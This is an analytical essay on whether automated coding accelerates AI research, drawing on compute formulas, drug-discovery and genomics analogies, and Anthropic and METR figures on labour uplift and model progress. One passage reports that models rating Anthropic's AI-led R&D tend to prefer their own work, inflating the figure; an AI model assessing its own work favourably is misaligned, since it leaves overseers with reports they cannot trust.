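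AI companies could also buy or rent more compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Under either formula, research would go four times faster if labour and experiment compute both rose fourfold, but only about twice as fast if labour alone did. But forecasters' baseline pace already includes rapid growth in compute, so only growth beyond the old trend counts as a speedup. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably isn't used for frontier AI, which leaves room for the leading companies to buy or rent a larger share. They would have to outbid its current users, and a sharp rise in chip production would require dramatic changes in an economy that already invests close to $1 trillion a year in AI.

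### Why better judgment acts like extra compute

Unlike all of these, choosing better experiments gets more out of both labour and chips. In either formula, doubling the share of useful experiments has the same effect as doubling *L* and *C* together, so it doubles the pace of research whatever the elasticity.

Faster coding raises only *L*. For a company that already has a tenfold labour uplift, the table compares doubling its labour again with doubling the share of experiments that prove useful.

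| Change | Cobb–Douglas, *a* = 0.55 | σ = 0.5, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Twice as much labour | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Twice the share of useful experiments | 7.1 | 3.6 |

The company would need 4.7 times as much experiment compute to get the same benefit under Cobb–Douglas, or 2.2 times as much with an elasticity of 0.5. When chips are very scarce, doubling the labour achieves almost nothing, and better judgment is one of the few improvements that would still help.

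A company that finds something useful in one experiment in ten can gain at most a factor of ten by choosing its experiments perfectly. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times faster. Part of that speedup probably comes from skill at carrying out experiments, which an automated coder would already have.

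Anthropic still finds Claude stronger at carrying out experiments than at choosing goals. If automated coding arrives before that changes, a company will have plenty of labour but still waste much of its compute on poor experiments.

Even a partial improvement in judgment would shorten the wait for the rest. Suppose closing the gap would take four years of research at the old pace. If instant coding makes research 1.66 times faster, closing it takes 29 months. If the AI's judgment also improves enough by the halfway point to double the share of useful experiments, the second half takes about 7 months instead of 14, and the total falls to 22. With an elasticity of 0.5, closing the gap takes 34 months without that improvement and 25 with it, so a severe shortage of chips adds only a few months when the labour uplift is as small as 2.5.

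Training better judgment takes experiments. A company that set aside a fifth of its experiment compute for this training would slow its other research by about 10% under Greenblatt's formula, or 15% with an elasticity of 0.5, until the better judgment began to help.

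## Whether cheap execution sped up discovery in other sciences

Automated coding would greatly reduce the labor in one step of AI research. Similar changes in other sciences have had very different results. Drug companies learned to make and test chemicals far faster, yet got fewer new drugs for their money. Cheap DNA sequencing soon revealed the causes of many rare diseases, but treatments followed slowly. Biologists spent fifty years working out the shapes of proteins in the laboratory, and then an AI system trained on their results predicted the shapes of most of the rest.

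### More candidates, fewer drugs per dollar

To find a drug, chemists make many molecules and test them on a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. The best go on to tests in cells and animals, and a few reach trials in patients. The early steps have become much cheaper. According to figures collected in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), combinatorial chemistry let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year by the end of the 1990s, by building large families of them from interchangeable parts. High-throughput screening, in which robots do the testing, has cut the cost of testing a collection of molecules tenfold since the mid-1990s.

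Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years, falling to roughly a hundredth of its 1950 level. In 2012, Scannell and other researchers named this trend "Eroom's law" after Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

Regulators approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010 and have approved roughly twice as many a year since, but companies spend far more on each, according to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026) reports that the number of drugs in development also rose, from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025.

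Scannell thinks the success of older drugs is arguably the most important cause. Those drugs cost almost nothing once their patents expire, so a new antidepressant has to be clearly better than several good, cheap ones. Companies have therefore moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has always gone badly. AI research has a milder form of this problem. A new training method also has to beat the best existing recipe, but a company can often add the method to that recipe, while a new drug usually competes with the old one.

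### Why a better test can beat more testing

Scannell's other main explanation is that the early tests poorly predict what works in patients. He and Bosley measure a test's predictive validity as the correlation between drug candidates' scores on the test and their later results in patients. A correlation of 0 means the test is useless, and 1 means it ranks every candidate correctly.

Suppose one candidate in 100 would work in patients, and a company takes only the highest-scoring ones into trials. If it tests ten times as many candidates, it can be ten times as selective. The table shows how many of the selected candidates would succeed under Scannell and Bosley's model, in which scores and results both follow bell curves.

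| Correlation between test and patients | Best 1 in 1,000 selected | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |

If the correlation is 0.4, a company that selects the best 1 in 1,000 candidates succeeds with 14% of its choices. Testing ten times as many raises this to 21%, but raising the correlation to 0.5 increases it to 23% with no extra testing. If the correlation is 0.2, raising it by 0.1 helps more than testing a hundred times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley think most people in drug discovery would consider a 0.1 improvement too small to notice.

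More testing is still valuable when the test is good. A hundredfold increase in testing adds 23 percentage points at a correlation of 0.5 but only about 3 at 0.2.

Adding more weak tests is a poor substitute for one good test. In another of Scannell and Bosley's examples, each test passes a tenth of the original candidates, and a tenth would truly succeed. For each good candidate it finds, a company has to screen 14 with a single test at a correlation of 0.9, 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three at 0.6. A second test can lower the success rate if its results mostly repeat those of the first and poorly predict outcomes in patients.

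Scannell and Bosley suspect that the best tests fall out of use because they succeed. Animal tests for infections and high blood pressure correctly identified effective drugs, those drugs became cheap, and companies lost interest in finding more. The diseases that still lack good drugs are mostly the ones that lack good tests. This remains a hypothesis, because nobody can give thousands of untried molecules to patients to find out how good a test is. The modest improvement since 2010 gives it some support, because much of that improvement came from rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, for which researchers can build better tests.

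The improvement in drug research may not last. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts the cost of a new drug at over $3.5 billion and finds that too many candidates still fail late in trials. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP boom* reports that the expected return on drug research in 2025 would have been only 2.9% without the new diabetes and weight-loss drugs.

Early results from AI-assisted drug discovery fit the argument about tests. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that AI-assisted drugs from small companies passed the first phase of trials, which mainly checks safety, 75% of the time, far more often than comparable drugs. In the second phase, which begins to test whether a drug works, they did no better than comparable drugs. Most of these companies used AI to design molecules for known targets, so AI may have given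 them better molecules but not better targets. Roland is more positive, pointing out that second-phase results would have got worse if AI had merely rushed weak drugs into trials. The sample is small. Across the industry, drug development took as long in 2025 as at any time in the past decade.

### Cheap sequencing and slow treatments

The cost of sequencing has fallen by a much larger factor. DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs* puts the cost of reading a human genome at over $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022, a roughly 180,000-fold drop. Human Progress' *San Diego startup goes toe-to-toe with gene-sequencing giant Illumina* (2026) reports that in February Element Biosciences announced a machine that reads one for $100. The 2001 and 2022 figures come from the US genome institute NHGRI and exclude the cost of interpreting the results.

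The typical delay between the first description of a rare disease and the discovery of its gene fell from 37 years in the early 1990s to almost zero after 2014, according to *A resource to explore the discovery of rare diseases*. Sequencing also enabled work that had hardly been possible before. UC Santa Cruz (2025) mentions tracing pathogens and choosing cancer therapies, and Ara's *The human genome, 25 years later* (2026) describes how genome analysis helped conservationists preserve the genetic diversity of the Iberian lynx.

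Treatments have come much more slowly. When President Clinton announced the first draft of the genome in 2000, he said that doctors would increasingly be able to cure Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancer by attacking their genetic roots. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) cites average delays of 13 years between a genetic finding and the first trial of a drug based on it, and 21 years between the finding and approval. Trials explain only part of the delay. *Timelines of translational science* found that new drug technologies took a median of 29 years from the start of research to the first trial, and 36 years to the first approved drug.

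Yet genetic findings are useful for choosing drug targets. Minikel and colleagues estimate that a drug is 2.6 times as likely to get from first trial to approval when genetic evidence links its target to the disease. This evidence comes from people, so it avoids the main weakness of tests in cells and mice. Here cheap execution gave researchers a better test as well as more data.

Drug companies have been slow to use genetic evidence. It supports only 4.8% of the drug programmes now in trials, hardly more than the 4.2% of programmes that companies have ended. *Disease stages and therapeutic hypotheses* found no rise in the share of trials of new treatment ideas for four neurodegenerative diseases that tested genetically supported targets, although the number of known genetic links grew. Some of the delay is unavoidable, because most of the genetic evidence is recent and many of the proteins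 are hard to reach with a drug. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports, however, that about 60% of drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had human genetic support. But Minikel and colleagues note that most genetic support emerged only after a company had chosen the target.

Biologists could soon list far more genetic differences than they could explain. Roderic Guigó, who worked on the genome project, acknowledged at a 25th-anniversary event in Madrid that researchers had underestimated how complex it would be to interpret genetic instructions, Ara reported.

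### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape determines much of what the protein does. For decades, the only reliable way to find the shape was to make the protein and examine it, often by X-ray crystallography. That work became far less laborious. Scannell and Bosley cite estimates that calculating a structure takes at least a thousand times fewer hours of work than it did 50 years earlier. Even so, biologists had solved only about 170,000 structures by 2020, according to Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*

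That year Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein shapes from amino acid sequences. In CASP, a long-running contest in which teams predict unreleased structures, the best entries of the 2010s had scored around 60 out of 100. AlphaFold 2 averaged in the high 80s to low 90s. Biologists now have over 200 million predicted structures, more than a thousand for each one they had solved in the laboratory, and use them to decide which experiments to run.

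Automated crystallography probably contributed more to this success through its accumulated data than through any single structure. Developers trained AlphaFold on the 170,000 solved structures, and the contest gave them a test they couldn't pass by memorising. The laboratory result was also very close to what biologists wanted to know. A prediction that matches the measured structure answers their question, whereas a good result in mice may mean little for patients.

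It hasn't shown whether changing that protein would help anyone. Scannell expects AI to have only a modest near-term effect on drug development, because AI has rarely made its greatest advances in the steps that hold the industry back.

### Automated search in machine learning

AI researchers have automated part of their own work before. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Zoph and Le of Google trained one neural network to propose designs for another. Their system used 800 chips to try 12,800 designs and found one that did slightly better on a standard image test than the best comparable human design. In 2018 a method called ENAS cut the computation needed for such searches about a thousandfold by having the candidate designs share parameters.

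Automated searches for neural network designs that used less compute brought mostly small improvements. Li and Talwalkar showed in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) that choosing designs at random from the same options, and stopping the bad ones early, worked at least as well as the search method ENAS. Much of the success therefore came from people's choice of which options to include. The Transformer, which people designed, was a much larger advance and lay outside those options.

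Coding agents can search more widely because they can write any program. Iyer describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that compares such an agent to a robot picking apples. The robot quickly takes all the fruit within its reach, including some that people missed, and then stops. In March 2026, agents could apparently find improvements to leading algorithms equivalent to about a week of skilled human work, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. If so, making agents cheaper adds little once they have found the improvements within their reach, while a more capable model can find others. Iyer concludes that research taste is still the main bottleneck.

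### Laboratories that run themselves

Robots now let AI systems run physical experiments with little human help. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, partly because its software had misread the X-ray patterns. The robots could make materials quickly, but the laboratory could not reliably identify them.

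The results of a more recent project were easier to check. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed over 36,000 reaction mixtures for producing a protein without living cells. People had chosen the protein and the goal. Ginkgo's automated laboratory made the mixtures and measured the amount of protein directly, so GPT-5 learned from each round whether its changes had worked. After six rounds, the cost of the protein was 40% lower.

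### Falling research productivity

Drug discovery is an extreme case of a common trend. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) described growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and found that productivity was falling sharply in every industry they examined. Doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and density kept doubling because companies hired more of them.

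Research tools improved greatly over those decades, but the decline continued. The better tools may still have slowed it, since nobody knows how productive researchers would have been without the improvements. The result is poor evidence that automation doesn't help, but it does show that a one-time increase in research effort doesn't permanently raise the pace of progress.

A rough calculation suggests how quickly the benefit might fade. If the required effort grew 18-fold over about 45 years of progress, it grew by roughly 6.6% with each year's worth of progress. Suppose automation makes research five times faster and staff numbers keep growing as before. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, the speedup would fall from 5 to 2.5 after about four and a half years. By then the industry would have made nearly 11 years more progress than it would have made at the old pace.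 A gap that would take four years to close at the old pace would close in less than a year. AI research may run out of easy ideas much faster than chip design did, but the decline would have to be several times steeper to keep a gap of that size open for long. Poor tests are a more serious problem, because they would reduce the initial speedup.

### Whether AI research has a faithful test

The cases differ most in how well researchers could tell, cheaply, whether a result was right.

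| Step that became cheap | What followed | What held progress back next |
|---|---|---|
| Making and testing molecules | Fewer new drugs per dollar | Tests that predict poorly what works in patients |
| Sequencing DNA | Disease genes found quickly, treatments slowly | Explaining what genes do and turning that into drugs |
| Solving protein structures | Accurate prediction of most other structures | Knowing which proteins to change to help patients |
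| Searching over network designs | Mostly small improvements | The options that people gave the search |

Fast execution led to fast discovery where a cheap test gave almost the same result as the final one. AI's recent mathematical discoveries fit this pattern, since a computer can check a proof completely.

AI research has such a test for some problems. An agent that speeds up chip code can time it on the chip that the company will use. But researchers try a new training method on a small run before the final test on a full-size model. The correlation between the two results matters as much as the correlation between results in mice and patients does in drug discovery. If it were 0.5, the first table suggests that automated coders who tested a hundred times as many ideas would double the share of full-size tests that succeed, from 23% to 46%. If it were 0.2, the share would rise only from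 5% to 7%.

In some ways AI companies are much better placed than drug companies. A training run takes months, while a drug takes a decade or more to develop, and a failed run harms no patients. An AI company can also test the same ideas at several sizes and measure how well the smaller runs predict the larger ones. It could then use some of its cheap labour to improve the small tests, and it can keep those improvements secret. Drug companies have little incentive to improve their tests because their competitors would benefit too.

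But the small tests probably don't work equally well for every kind of idea. Some methods help only in large models, and others stop helping there. Scannell and Bosley's point about the best tests may also apply, since researchers have presumably already adopted many of the improvements that show up clearly in small models. A growing share of the rest may be undetectable in small models. Testing an idea in several small models of similar size wouldn't help much, because the results would mostly repeat one another.

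An approach like AlphaFold's might improve the test. Automated coders could run many small and medium-sized experiments, and a company could train a model on the results to predict which ideas will work at larger sizes. Wen and colleagues' system, which was trained on published experiments to predict which of two ideas would do better, is an early version. But AlphaFold was trained on 170,000 solved protein structures, while a company completes only a few full-size runs a year. Predictions might therefore become reliable for medium-sized models long before they do for the largest ones.

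Tests of research directions are the least reliable of all. A company can check within a week whether a new optimizer trains a small model faster, but it may take years to find out whether it should have been working on optimizers. Citations and expert ratings are available sooner, but they correlate only loosely with how important the research turns out to be. An AI trained on them could propose thousands of directions a day, but the company would still struggle to decide which ones to use its chips on.

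## What happened inside AI companies as coding was automated

In early 2025, people wrote almost all of Anthropic's code. By September 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 90% of it. If faster coding speeds up AI research, Anthropic's research should have accelerated over that period. Claude should also have started choosing research directions if models that become skilled at coding also develop research judgment.

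Anthropic's experience is only a partial experiment, because the company also bought chips and hired staff during the same period, and nobody knows how fast it would have progressed if people had kept writing the code. People there still direct and review what Claude writes, so coding isn't fully automated. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, but OpenAI describes a similar division of work, in which its automated "research intern" carries out defined tasks and people set the priorities.

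### Anthropic's figures

| Measure | First figure | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 | 5.8, 8 and over 45 times in the first three quarters of 2026 |
| Staff estimates of their own labour uplift | About 4 times in March 2026 | About 12 times in October |
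| Share of AI R&D led by Claude | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August |

The share of code measures how much of the typing Claude has taken over, not how much faster the work goes. An engineer who designs a function in detail for Claude to write adds as much to this figure as one who gives Claude a vague goal and leaves. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) that Anthropic gave the September share in a securities filing.

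Code per engineer is a closer measure of speed. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster when Claude could work alone for hours. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The figure of over 45 comes from the same filing as the September share. If code was counted the same way for both figures, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, and the value of the work is unlikely to have risen as much.

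Some of the new code is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic had put this work off, presumably because it wasn't worth four years of anyone's time, so the fixes shouldn't count as four years saved. Claude more clearly saved time when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. It found the faulty setting in about two hours, where an engineer would normally have taken two or three days.

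The last row of the table comes from measurements that Anthropic began to publish in September 2026. Anthropic's models rated how much of the company's AI R&D Claude had led under human supervision. Models tend to prefer their own work, as Epoch AI found in its November tests, so the 26% figure may be too high. The rise since February is harder to dismiss if the rating method stayed the same. Claude could also lead work without choosing it, such as a long hunt for a bug or a search for the best settings, after a person had decided that the model was worth building.

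### Why staff estimates need checking

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each developer worked on a list of issues, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them about 20% slower.

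They had therefore overestimated their speed with AI by roughly half. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same proportion, the uplift they put at 4 in March would be about 2.7, and the 12 they reported in October would be 8. Both would still be large. There is no particular reason to expect the same error, though, because the developers in the trial had little experience with AI tools, which were also much weaker then, while Anthropic's staff use AI tools all day.

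Repeating the trial with newer models would help, but it has become hard to do. METR (2026) had new data on developers by February 2026. According to Kwa, however, developers had come to prefer working with AI so strongly that METR could no longer measure the uplift in a randomised trial. Such a trial needs people to do some of their work without AI. If developers refuse, or withhold the tasks on which AI would help them most, the trial will underestimate how useful AI is. METR had to rely on self-reports instead, and engineers and researchers from a range of workplaces reported an uplift of around 2.

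In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing and granularity of the questions, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

The March and October estimates in the table aren't directly comparable either. The March poll asked research staff to compare their output with what they would have produced without AI. The October figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated the answers as very loose evidence.

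Taken literally, a twelvefold uplift would also imply faster progress than anyone has measured. By Greenblatt's formula, it would make research almost four times faster and overall progress about three times faster, if experiment compute stayed on its old trend. METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast. Staff may be overestimating the uplift, labour may matter less than the formula assumes, or the easy ideas may be running out, as Cotra suggests.

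### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa's July 2026 note tries to work out the labour uplift from what Anthropic's staff produce instead of from what they believe. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps them with nothing else. In the simplest version of the model,

labour uplift = (increase in code) ^ (share of time once spent coding)

so eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

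An eightfold rise in code doesn't mean that people code eight times faster, because they may also have changed how long they spend on it. Two very different situations would produce the same rise:

| | Extra code has little value | Extra code has high value |
|---|---|---|
| Code written per hour of coding | 23 times as much | 4.2 times as much |
| Share of time now spent coding | 17% | 95% |
| Labour uplift | 2.75 | 3.07 |

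In the first situation, more code is of little use without more thought about what to test and what the results mean. Researchers therefore shift most of their time to thinking, and the amount of code rises eightfold only because coding has become 23 times faster. In the second, code can replace much of the other work, for example when testing ten variants is easier than reasoning about which is best. Researchers then code almost all day, so a modest increase in coding speed is enough to produce the same eightfold rise.

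The uplift is almost the same in both situations because a large gain in speed on work of little extra value is worth about as much as a small gain on valuable work. Kwa points out that this agreement is partly luck, since the two effects happen to cancel when code output rises about 7.4 times. At 45 times, the same two situations would give uplifts of 3.7 and 16, and the simple formula would give 6.7. Neither extreme is believable, because the first requires coding to have become 550 times faster and the second requires researchers to do nothing but code. Even so, the summer figure is a much weaker guide to the uplift than the spring one was.

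All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines to their projects when they could use AI. If AI has lengthened Anthropic's code by a factor in the middle of that range, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold after adjusting for this. If AI also speeds up critical code less than routine code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 1.8 to 2.1.

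Researchers may also write code just because it has become easy or enjoyable. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one quick check. A reader of Kwa's note had a related worry about product development, because their team could test many more ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

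Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and would go higher if AI also helps with reading, writing or planning. If AI made all the other work 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Others at METR disagree with the note's assumptions and its conclusion. The two situations in the table imply different gaps between automating coding and automating research. If extra code has little value, the researcher's judgment is already the scarce input, and even faster coding would add almost nothing. Anthropic could help settle which situation holds by publishing how its researchers now divide their time.

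### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's progress from the inside. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR runs on donations, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

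Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, but could refuse individual requests. METR saw the test scores of unreleased models, though it neither asked nor was allowed to use them. It also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Outsiders usually date a model by its public release, but a company may start using a model for research months earlier, and some models are never released.

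METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate relies partly on unreleased models, and Mowshowitz notes that it was about 1.7 before METR included the newest of them. The public models' scores alone could also fit a single jump in the spring with no lasting change of pace.

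The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include or how to build the index. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so its own scores would be the better guide to its progress. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster. Todd had offered a similar explanation for the jump in the spring.

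Most of METR's team concluded from the index and other evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It found no acceleration on the fourth, which tested whether models could write working code in only five attempts and without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't trained their models for such conditions, but it also had little data from before the first reasoning models. If the pace of progress has doubled only on tasks with checkable answers, the skills that an automated coder lacks may be developing no faster than before.

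### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could list the important evidence it had to leave out, but not describe it. Readers must therefore rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

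An earlier case shows how much confidential evidence can matter. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

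The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In April, Anthropic had described the acceleration as "well short" of a doubling due to AI. When it released Opus 5.5 in the autumn, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. By early November it was telling investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

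METR's result also surprised people who had followed the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Wishful thinking is less likely to explain a result that the people who produced it didn't expect. The evidence could still have been misleading, because Anthropic decided what METR could see.

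### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic withheld the reasons for the 80% estimate, along with other information.

The published figures fit this change over time. The table below estimates the labour uplift from each quarter's code per engineer, using Kwa's simple formula. It then uses Greenblatt's formula to estimate the effect on research and on overall progress, assuming experiment compute stays on its old trend.

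| Quarter | Code per engineer | Labour uplift | Pace of research | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| April–June 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| July–September 2026 | 45 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

On this estimate, faster coding raised overall progress by only about a fifth in late 2025, so if a doubling had already begun, most of it must have come from something else. By the summer of 2026, faster coding alone could have doubled the pace. The average speedup over the four quarters is about 1.6, compared with METR's 1.9. The last row is the least reliable, because much of the extra code may have had little value. The table also leaves out any help AI gave with work other than coding.

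Interviews with staff suggest how faster coding sped up research. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland had this kind of change in mind when they argued that companies would work differently once coding took little effort. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

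Progress can also accelerate without automated coding. Epoch AI dates one acceleration to April 2024, when people still wrote nearly all the code. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the doubling it found is in addition to most of that earlier acceleration. Another new training method, like the one behind reasoning models, could have caused the second acceleration. The strongest public reason to credit AI this time is that the output of Anthropic's engineers rose at the same time as the pace of progress, but that timing doesn't show that one caused the other.

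### Tadepalli's case for chips

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a company can also speed up research by giving its researchers more chips for experiments. Tadepalli argued on 28 November that this accounts for much of what METR had credited to AI. Tadepalli reasoned from what a sensible company would do if its researchers suddenly became more productive, not from inside information.

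Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive. They now have *K* times as many experiments ready to run, so each additional chip is worth more than before. If chips cost the same however many it uses, the company should raise its experiment compute by the same factor *K*. Tadepalli puts both increases into Greenblatt's formula:

research progress = *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

Measured by the exponents, AI labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain and the extra chips for 45%. Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives 44% for AI labour and 36% for experiment compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) explains that METR attributed the remaining 20% to other causes.

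If this is right, AI has raised researchers' productivity by much less than the doubling of progress seemed to imply. Under the formula, if experiment compute stays on its old trend, making research 2.5 times faster takes a labour uplift of 5.3. If compute also rises 2.5-fold above its trend, an uplift of 2.5 is enough. This lower uplift is Kwa's central estimate, and about a fifth of what staff reported in October.

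The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- **Chips don't get more expensive as the company uses more of them.** Tadepalli accepts that this is probably false, because the company has to buy the chips at short notice or take them from training and customers. But for AI to account for 80% of the gain from the two inputs, the cost of an extra chip would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of experiment compute.
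- **The company adjusts quickly.** If Anthropic was slow to move chips to its researchers, AI deserves more of the credit. To bring AI's part up to 80%, it would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this very hard to believe, since AI companies constantly reconsider how to use their compute.
- **Labour and compute have roughly equal weight.** With a much higher weight for labour, AI would again get most of the credit. Tadepalli thinks this unlikely because, by Epoch AI's estimates, companies spend less on staff than on compute for research.
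- **Labour and compute can replace each other about as easily as the formula assumes.** If they are complements, a company needs the extra chips even more. AI's part would then stay below 75% even if the cost of an extra chip rose fourfold with each doubling.

METR's interviews give Tadepalli's argument some support. One researcher told METR that the work was "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. However, METR also reported seeing no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the following year, which might seem to count against the argument. Tadepalli replies that there would be no bottleneck if Anthropic could keep adding chips.

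The argument lacks a record of how many chips Anthropic's researchers used. Tadepalli infers the increase from the company's incentives, and a company short of chips for paying customers might not have been able to act on them. A few more of Anthropic's reports on how it allocates compute would show whether experiment compute has been growing faster than before, and by how much.

In Tadepalli's account, the company gives its researchers more chips because AI has made them more productive. Neither increase would have happened without AI, so in that sense AI caused both, and METR's 80% could still be right. The distinction between the two increases matters more for future progress, because software can raise a researcher's productivity again within months, while a company can raise its experiment compute only as fast as it can buy chips or take them from other uses. If nearly half of the acceleration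 needs more chips, it will be harder to repeat.

### Who chose what to work on

There is much less evidence that AI has taken over the direction of research. METR found that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia, METR judged that AI couldn't yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Brinsa mentions early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of training.

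Anthropic described the same division in April, when it wrote that the acceleration from Mythos Preview was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". In the first weeks of use, several staff members thought the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed. In some cases, Claude had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Other staff impressions of AI's research ability will probably need the same kind of correction.

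These findings are consistent with Claude leading 26% of AI R&D in August. AI R&D includes a lot of debugging, data preparation and routine testing, so Claude could lead a quarter of it without deciding which kind of model to build. Anthropic's study of coding sessions fits this explanation, since people made about 70% of the planning decisions. However, most of those sessions came from customers, and they ended in April, before most of the rise in AI-led work.

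A breakdown of the 26% by type of task would be far more informative than the total. If the share for choosing which experiments to run had risen from zero to 10%, that would be evidence of a short gap between automating coding and automating AI research. If the whole rise came from engineering, it would show only that coding agents had become more independent.

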